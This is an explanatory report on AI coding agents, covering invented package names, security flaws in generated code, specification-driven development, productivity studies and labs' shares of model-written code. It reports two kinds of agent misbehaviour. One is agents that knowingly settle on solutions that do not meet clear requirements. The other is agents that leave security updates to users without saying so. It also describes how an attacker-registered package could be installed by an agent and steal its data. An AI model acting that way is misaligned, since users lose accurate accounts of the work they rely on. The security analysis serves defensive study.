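*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. In 2024, an earlier study using the same questions found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open model in the new test had caught up with the others. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. A few of those names are in an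 organisation's reserved namespace, so an attacker could not register them.

Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and one of those packages certainly contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

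These models couldn't look anything up when they answered questions. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can choose another one. But if an attacker has registered the name, the agent installs the attacker's package without getting an error. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the malicious code could then run in the agent's environment and steal data from it. Churilov didn't test agents, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

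Real packages also become dangerous as people discover flaws in them. A model may choose an old version because that version was common in its training data. Even a good choice will need updates after the agent has finished, and the agent may never run on the project again. Deng and colleagues list updating vulnerable packages among the tasks that agents left to users without making this clear. Each unneeded package adds more outside code to keep up to date, but none of these studies counted unneeded packages. The expense tracker avoided the problem by using Python without any outside packages.

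### Models can also find the flaws

The models that write insecure code can often find the same kinds of flaws when asked. Deng and colleagues began their audit with two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, that examined every application. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to exploit each one safely and kept 1,287, of which the two human reviewers accepted 1,186, or 92%. Two outside experts audited 20 of the applications by hand and found no additional vulnerabilities. The system also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

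The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time and 14 million tokens per application. That is far more than a quick final check, but it could be worthwhile for an application that holds customers' records. It may also help to use a different model for the audit than the one that wrote the code. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best agent produced working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, but for 44.0% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents did. A second model might notice what the first one missed, though writing secure code and finding flaws in existing code are different skills.

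AI models can also find flaws in code written by experienced programmers. Ong and Vikati note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in decades-old software. Besides reading code, many of the tools described by tl;dr sec run it to confirm a suspected flaw, write a repair, or use a second agent to try to prove the first one wrong. Finding flaws faster also creates work for the people who fix them. According to Resilient Cyber, the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software, published 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. The figures don't show how many of those flaws a model found. More than 20 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to find and repair flaws in important open-source packages, including ones that no longer have a maintainer.

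### Would a person have done better?

None of these studies gave the same tasks to human programmers, so they can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. On SusVibes, the programmers who first wrote the features would score 0% for security, because the benchmark includes only features they implemented insecurely. That score wouldn't show how they would do on other tasks.

The security organisation OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of the applications in its data, compared with 64% in the sample of generated applications. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the applications and the methods of finding flaws were very different. Four AI audits followed by human checks would probably find more flaws in human-written code too.

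A survey by the security company UpGuard has a similar limitation, because it selected websites that use Supabase, whether an agent or a person had built them. UpGuard checked about 300,000 sites and found 16,326 with tables that anyone could read, Abbi Labs reports. These figures don't show how often AI was responsible, though Antipov (2026) blames it in the headline *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to close the database").

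A fair comparison of agents and programmers would give both the same specifications, without mentioning the weakness being tested, and run the same hidden attacks on both sets of programs. It would also include the colleagues and tools that normally check a programmer's work. The result would help a company choose between an agent and a programmer, but many users of hosted builders would otherwise have put nothing online. Even if their code is as secure as a professional's, it creates a risk to other people's data that didn't exist before.

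## What happens to requirements and prototypes when a first version is cheap?

People can now find out what they want by trying a working program instead of having to describe it in advance. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, and agents do far better when they are given clear requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 projects based on real freelance jobs. The model completed 6% of them from the client's opening request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start.

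### Why planning came first

In a traditional software project, analysts first asked future users what they needed and wrote down the answers as requirements. Designers then worked out how the parts would fit together and what the screens would look like. Some teams also built a prototype, a rough version for trying out an idea. With the expense tracker, the team could have learned during these steps, before most of the programming, that the user budgets from payday to payday.

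The usual reason for this order was that mistakes take more work to fix the later people find them. While "monthly" is just a word in a document, correcting it takes a minute. After release, the same correction may mean changing the code, tests, instructions and stored records. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) cites a 1988 estimate by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio that mistakes in requirements could cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix once the software was in use, the highest published ratio the paper's author had seen. But across 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently take more effort.

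O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile methods, which deliver software in small steps. He reasons that if changes stayed cheap, a team should make each decision as late as possible and build only what it needs now. The case for skipping early planning therefore depends on whether agents keep later changes cheap, which a cheap first version doesn't guarantee.

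Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, expected a project's first version to fail, so in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he advised teams to plan to throw one away. Anderson (2000) explains in *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 3)* that Brooks was comparing software teams to chemical engineers, who might test a desalination process at 10,000 gallons a day before building a plant for two million. *11. Plan to Throw One Away* (2018) reproduces the passage in which Brooks says that delivering the throwaway version to customers gains time but makes users miserable and gives the product a bad reputation.

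By the 1995 edition, Brooks had changed his mind and preferred to grow a program in small steps. His earlier advice had assumed that a team finishes each stage before it starts the next, according to *mythical man month planning for change* (2011).

### When a working version takes minutes

Five attempts at a web application would come to about $16 at GPT-6.2 Sol's average cost on Vibe Code Bench. Most would have some broken features, but a faulty version often shows whether an idea is worth pursuing. Someone who can't decide whether a tracker should open with a list, a calendar or a chart can try all three.

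Some product teams were already working this way in 2025. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 designers, engineers, researchers, product managers and founders in May and June of that year for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*. Several started with a clickable prototype instead of detailed pictures of each screen, and checked whether the steps made sense before worrying about appearance. Designers could do this without waiting for an engineer. For large projects that had to match a design exactly, participants still preferred conventional design tools.

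Users can also notice problems in a program that they might miss in a document. Someone who reads "shows monthly totals by category" will probably agree with it, but may notice the wrong month as soon as real totals appear. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), a study in which users helped design health displays, found that AI tools made it much faster to turn a participant's idea into an interactive version.

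The evidence for faster prototyping is mostly personal accounts. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that working parts of prototypes were produced within minutes, but this is based on its authors' own experience. Neither that paper nor the interviews measured whether users ended up with software that suited them better.

### Building without knowing how to program

People who can't program can now build prototypes too. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) is a step-by-step guide for medical staff who want to make their own software. A nurse may know exactly which readings should trigger a warning, which even an experienced programmer may not know.

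Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that knowing the task well matters more than a background in programming. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python could rank as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script must enforce and spotting a case it got wrong, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would rank as a beginner.

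A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from working knowledge of the subject, and deeper expertise added little. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

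Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a rate within seven percentage points of the software workers' rate.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave instructions and by who corrected whom, so a session that went badly could make its user look less knowledgeable. Anthropic compared only similar tasks, but that doesn't remove this problem. The study also couldn't show whether anyone later used the software or whether it was secure, so an application that lets customers open one another's invoices could still count as a verified success.

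People in the study could also change course during a session, which a one-pass build doesn't allow. A typical session had about four rounds of prompting and agent work. The user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who gives the agent only one prompt has to include their decisions about what to do in that prompt or leave them to the agent.

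### Build first, or specify first?

When code takes little effort to produce, some developers build something immediately and use it to learn what they need. Others put more work into the specification and leave the code to the agent.

Building a prototype first suits people who don't yet know what they want. Even clients paying thousands of dollars may not mention every requirement at the start. When clients in the freelance conversations behind *SWE-Clar* added requirements after their opening request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest came later. A prototype might have brought out some of the later ones sooner.

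The drawback is that code can become more tangled as agents keep extending it, as it did in SlopCodeBench. If this makes each further change harder, Beck's condition for deciding late doesn't hold.

Developers can avoid this by following Brooks's original advice to throw away the prototype's code and keep what they learned from it. Krieger did something similar with his first two translations of a Python program. A program that cost $3 is much easier to throw away than one that took a team six months.

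Developers who write a specification first often call this spec-driven development. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro take them through a specification, a design or plan, and a list of tasks before the agent starts coding. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, almost all of them added in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed Reddit discussions and examined 266 active repositories.

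The agent usually drafted the specification and the developer corrected it. Most interviewees who used these tools but hadn't built one read only parts of the drafts or asked another agent to review them. They mainly used the method for large new features and skipped it for bugs and small changes.

Most practitioners thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that it had improved the code.

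The benefit may come partly from writing itself. Some practitioners said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest an experiment to test this, in which some developers write a specification that the agent never receives. If those projects also turned out better, clearer thinking would account for much of the improvement.

Specifications also go out of date. A developer might change a website to log people out after 60 minutes instead of 30 and forget to update the specification. An agent that later reads the specification may change the limit back. In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, although this count leaves out edits made before a file was moved.

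Students treated their specifications in much the same way. In the projects described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), only 12% of specifications changed after coding began. One student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec", and in one project 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders. A specification that an agent writes from such a prompt is mostly guesswork, as the code would be.

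### What happens when the agent finds out first

*SWE-Clar* shows how much an agent can gain by asking questions. Its 100 projects came from jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 projects. GLM-5.3 Flash, a weaker model, passed every test on 5% of projects without asking questions, 39% after asking them, and 71% when given the full requirements.

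Part of this improvement came from finding out technical details, such as which command would start the program. The tests depended on that command, but a human client might not care what it was. The simulated client also had an answer to every question, whereas a real client may never have thought about details such as when a month begins. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, the agents could explain what the client wanted but still built it wrong.

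When a working program already exists, an agent can get its answers by running it. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, July 2026) applied this idea to the 200 programs in *ProgramBench*. One agent studies the original by trying empty inputs, deliberate mistakes and unusual combinations of options, and records the results in a specification. It writes no code for the new version. A second agent writes the new program from the specification and can still run the original when something is unclear.

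Separating the two jobs is meant to stop an agent from coding too early or losing information it has already found. For example, the program gomplate fills in text templates using many groups of built-in functions. Working alone, GPT-5.5 found the complete list of groups at its fourth step but never mentioned six of them again. Its version of gomplate left out those six groups and failed 126 tests as a result.

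| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed with SpecFirst | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 → $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 → $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 → $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 → $0.53 |

Chen and colleagues report relative gains of 6.9% to 21.3%, or 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The method helped GPT-5.5 most on the 29 hardest programs, where its average rose from 30.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 13 programs, up from 3.

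SpecFirst cost 48% to 130% more, which might explain some of this. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget wouldn't have helped a single agent, because it always stopped on its own with most of its steps unused. But they didn't compare SpecFirst with other ways of spending the extra money, such as having a second agent look for faults in the finished program.

Many of the failures would remain even with a perfect specification. In 52% of the 50 failed tests the researchers examined, the specification was correct but the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the specification was incomplete, wrong or too vague, and the remaining 8% came from the test environment. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one way an agent can depart from a clear requirement. The agent considers a solution that would meet the requirement, then settles on one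 that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

SpecFirst needs a source of answers to its questions. An existing system can provide them, but for a new idea a person has to, so SpecFirst is better suited to replacing an old system than to inventing a new one.

### Choices nobody knew they had made

People can't answer a question they don't know exists. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer adding privacy rules to a system for reviewing conference papers. The agent writes a long plan that hides reviewers' names from authors. The plan looks sensible, so the programmer approves it without noticing that reviewers will still see authors' names. He might have wanted to hide both, but the plan never presented this as a choice.

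The tool Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about such choices. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit and writes tests for each one. In an experiment, 14 programmers added one feature to the conference system with Aporia and another with Claude Code. Both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the participants described the rules they had built.

When participants used Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted what the program did, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. One participant believed that outsiders could see nothing, but the program let outsiders open the papers. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia and didn't report more mental effort. The experiment was small and gave participants 25 minutes for each task, and Aporia's tests may account for some of the improvement.

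Some participants found certain questions irrelevant or too obvious, so an agent also has to know when to ask. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that the agent look for cases where two reasonable readings of a request lead to different results. If someone gets paid on the 25th, a purchase on March 28 could belong to March or to the next pay period. An agent building the expense tracker could notice this ambiguity before writing any code and ask the user which one they meant.

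Developers can also look for gaps themselves. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers 40 practices for making decisions explicit before an agent fills in missing details. Each had the support of most of the 15 practitioners consulted, but this doesn't show that the practices lead to better software.

### Prototypes that stay in use

A prototype can go online minutes after someone thinks of it. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that AI has removed the delay that separated a prototype from a finished product, and that many of the people now building prototypes can't tell which parts are fragile. One product manager interviewed by Li, Hou and colleagues did recognise the risk, saying that the interface looked fine but wasn't ready for a large audience because it hadn't been through security checks or code review.

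Other people release such programs anyway, as the unfinished login page in the audit by Deng and colleagues shows. None of these studies counted how many prototypes end up in regular use, so it isn't clear how common this is.

People may also keep a first version because it stops them from imagining another. Designers tend to stay close to an example they have seen, which researchers call design fixation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises evidence from design contests that when entrants can see the leading submissions, average quality rises but entries become less original. In an experiment cited in *FocusGen* (2026), people who used AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than those who used traditional sources of inspiration.

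The evidence is weaker for software. One designer told Li, Hou and colleagues that a decent first result "feels good enough to move on", which can mean skipping the harder work that leads to something original. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) analyses six tools for building websites and looks for where inexperienced users accept a default design. Neither study measured fixation in an experiment.

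Asking for several different designs before looking at any of them is a simple precaution that now costs a few dollars. Another designer in the interviews always sets aside time to think alone before using AI.

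## Does faster coding mean more finished software?

Programmers who use AI produce much more code, but the amount of finished software has grown far less. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. More new apps are reaching the app stores, but their total use is no higher than that of earlier batches of new apps.

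### When only part of the job gets faster

Writing code is one part of making software. People also have to find out what users need, review changes, test the result and release it. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of speeding up one part of a system, applies here too. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

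1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, so *f* is 0.4, and an agent makes that part 10 times as fast. Coding now takes 1.6 hours and everything else still takes 24, so the programmer finishes the week's work in 25.6 hours, about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other 24 hours would remain, and the overall speedup would be only about 1.7 times. Doubling the agent's speed would save another 48 minutes a week, while making the other work one and a half times as fast would save eight hours.

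The formula assumes that the other work takes as long as before. If reviewing and testing the extra code added 20% to those 24 hours, the overall gain would fall from 1.6 to 1.3.

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same tasks as before, but when code takes less time to write, new work becomes worth doing. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33%, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the engineer keeps working for eight hours and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the gain look like 50%.

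The gain in value should be between these two figures if the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. The range widens as the speed-up grows. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved. A polished dashboard for data that hardly anyone looks at might be one.

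### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

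The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

AI use can explain at least part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. By this method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It might have come from better models, automated review, or something unrelated to AI, so the full effect of AI was probably to raise output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use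 it. Other analyses of the same data found smaller gains.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output changed little when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and was highest among the heaviest users.

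The count still doesn't measure how useful the extra code was. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for those that added features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that came with generated code. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers only revert faults they notice, and automated tools had taken over much of the review.

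The gain was also expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, much faster than the number of pull requests. The company set no spending limit and strongly encouraged people to use AI, so most other companies will probably see a smaller gain.

### From code to releases

A pull request is only one step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because some developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

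| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects a developer worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures combine the effects of code-completion tools, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work unattended. AI writing long-winded code is probably not the only reason for the fall from 17.3 to 1.3. That could inflate the line count, but it wouldn't explain why releases rose so much less than commits or pull requests.

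The researchers blame the human work needed at each stage. They fitted a model of production to the results for code completion, which speeds up only the typing. In that model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. This ceiling is lower than Amdahl's law suggests, partly because programmers in the model can't spend the time they save on reviewing or releasing. In practice they can, and the newer agents also do some of the later work. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, far above that ceiling.

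The estimate for releases is less certain than the others. It covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, which excludes most of the sample and anyone who released a first program with an agent's help. The developers adopted these agents in 2025, so the figures don't apply to the models of late 2026.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap in the internal records of 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects they finished didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to be getting bigger either. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which took longer and sent more changes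 back for revision.

The coding gains in this study are smaller partly because it counts everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the tools. But the code and the finished work come from the same firms, so low use can't explain why one rose much more than the other.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much new software was released to the public. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps partly recovered after a long decline.

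To measure use, the researchers counted the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, or the ratings for apps on Apple's store. These totals didn't rise in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may not be very good. Good apps may also be harder to find, since people have no more time to try apps than before and there are now 100,000 to choose from instead of 40,000. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and also exclude software that companies build for their own staff, which may be useful without appearing in a store.

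### The trial in which AI slowed people down

All these studies observed people who had chosen to use AI, or whose employers had. A randomised trial avoids the risk of selection bias. The best-known is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

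The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The result dates from early 2025, and the tools have changed so much since then that it is weak evidence about today's agents.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. The researchers think AI probably did speed people up by early 2026, but they consider these results weak evidence of how much.

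The main problem with METR's (2026) trial was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. METR also had trouble measuring time because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

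In November 2026, METR piloted a study design in which every participant uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final results after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models still speed people up, at least on a task with a clear score, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

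Better models may also explain part of the growth in the larger studies. Demirer and colleagues found that, among early adopters of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. A separate study of one company, by He and colleagues, found no extra gain for AI users after any new model and links the growth to practice instead. But so few developers at that company still worked without AI that a benefit from better models would have been hard to detect.

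### Why the numbers disagree

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different productivity-related measures in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, because they may be measuring different things.

Suppose an agent changes the expense tracker so that months run from payday to payday. The change might take 200 lines of code in three pull requests, go out in one release, and bring in no new users. A study of pull requests would count three units of output, a study of releases one, and a study of downloads none, even if the change was exactly what the owner needed.

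In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) argues that there is no objective measure of how fast a team develops software, because features, bugs and pull requests vary in size. He defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends, which none of the large studies measures directly. The volume of code can also grow much more than the pace of research. Anthropic reports a very steep rise in code per engineer, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

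People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points on average, believing it had helped when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

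Records of what people did with an agent can mislead in a similar way. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its staff to estimate that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand. But people choose jobs the agent does well, including some they would never have done without it. METR treats the result as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain.

### New projects and existing code

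Most of this evidence concerns people changing software that already exists. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

METR's first trial used mature projects that the participants knew well, where AI probably had the least to offer. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he didn't submit large, open-ended work on new software, although AI might have helped more there. The second trial included smaller and newer projects, but its new recruits still showed little measurable gain, perhaps because they also chose not to submit some tasks.

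The GitHub study's count of "projects" is the number of repositories a developer contributed to, including old ones, so it doesn't directly measure new projects. The study also leaves out app builders such as Replit and Lovable, and people who had never used GitHub before they tried an agent. App store figures are a better measure of new products, though they don't show which apps an agent built.

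None of these studies randomly assigned people to build a whole new program with or without an agent, so claims about the time saved by a one-pass build are based mostly on estimates, such as Epoch AI's estimate that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. Even that comparison makes little sense for someone who can't program, because they wouldn't have built anything without an agent. If they make a private expense tracker and use it every week, it is a finished program, but none of these counts would include it.

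## How much of their own code do AI labs leave to models?

Anthropic and Google say that models now write most of their new code. Anthropic put its share above 90% in September 2026, but it estimates that its Claude models led only 26% of its AI research and development in August.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's first figures come from its *When AI builds itself*, which describes how its models have taken over parts of the work of building new ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes a vaguer statement from the company's August risk report. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's IPO filings, as summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief.

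| Period | Company | Share written by models | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | "in the low single digits" | Merged code |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, which engineers then approved |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80%" | Merged code |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | A "large majority" | Code merged into production, meaning the software the company runs |
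| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

These figures easily change meaning as people repeat them. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the share sale and refers to "Claude's code" in its headline, but the codebase is Anthropic's and includes much more than the model. Claude itself consists mostly of numbers learned in training, while the code runs that training and the products built around the model.

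OpenAI's statements are harder to compare with these because they tend to describe how much people use agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that use among staff who aren't developers had grown 137-fold by June. Someone who gives an agent one small task counts as a user, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much of the code Codex writes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. Codex's share of the code is clear for one internal OpenAI product, because Lopopolo's team required Codex to write every line.

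### Ninety-one per cent or ten

The share of code that a model writes depends on whether you count lines or changes. Suppose a company merges ten changes in a week. A model writes one change of 9,000 lines, and people write the other nine, at 100 lines each. The model has written 91% of the lines but only 10% of the changes. If the long change moves old records into a new format and the short ones fix faults that customers complained about, most customers would notice only the human work. Neither percentage shows how long anyone spent on the changes or who decided that the company needed them.

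In a footnote to its May figure, Anthropic explains that it divides the number of lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude by the total number of lines merged. It considers the result conservative because its tracing system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The 20% not traced to Claude is therefore not all human work.

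According to the same footnote, Anthropic's leaders had already said publicly that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but they were including scripts and experimental code, which engineers often use once and throw away. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the post, although Anthropic had measured "more than 80%" in production.

This makes the apparent rise between May and September hard to interpret. A "contribution" could be a line, a commit or a pull request, and the brief from 金融界 doesn't define it. If the September figure includes scripts, the share may not have risen at all, since the leaders' estimate on that basis was already 90%. The long-term change, from a few per cent to more than 80%, is much too large to be explained by any plausible difference in counting.

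All these shares also describe only new code, not the whole codebase. A company might add 100,000 lines a month to a program that started with a million lines written by people. If models write 90% of the additions and nobody deletes anything, models will have written 49% of the program after a year. Its maintainers will still have to read a lot of human-written code.

A high share is also weak evidence of high productivity. If people type as much code as before, a machine-written share of 80% means the company produces five times as much code, and 90% means ten times as much. But a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

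### Output per engineer

Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

| Quarter | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
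| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times |

The first two figures come from Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, who used the company's chart. Anthropic published the third, and 金融界 reported the fourth from the filing.

The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is much bigger than either earlier one. Engineers may have started running many more agents at once, but the company may also have counted differently. The figures up to the second quarter cover merged lines per "active contributor", a group that includes everyone who wrote any code in the previous 12 months. The third-quarter figure covers code "contributed" per engineer. If it includes scripts, or leaves out people who contribute only occasionally, it would be higher even if nobody worked differently.

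Judging by how much Anthropic's code output has grown, people there probably type even less of the code than the share not credited to Claude. In 2024, people wrote nearly all of it. If they had written 20% of eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer would have been typing 1.6 times as much as in 2024. That is unlikely at a company where one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. By the third quarter, 10% of 45 times as much code would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Most of the lines that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude must therefore come from other software or from gaps in the tracing. If people still typed as much as in 2024, the machine-written share would be 87.5% at eight times the output and about 98% at 45 times.

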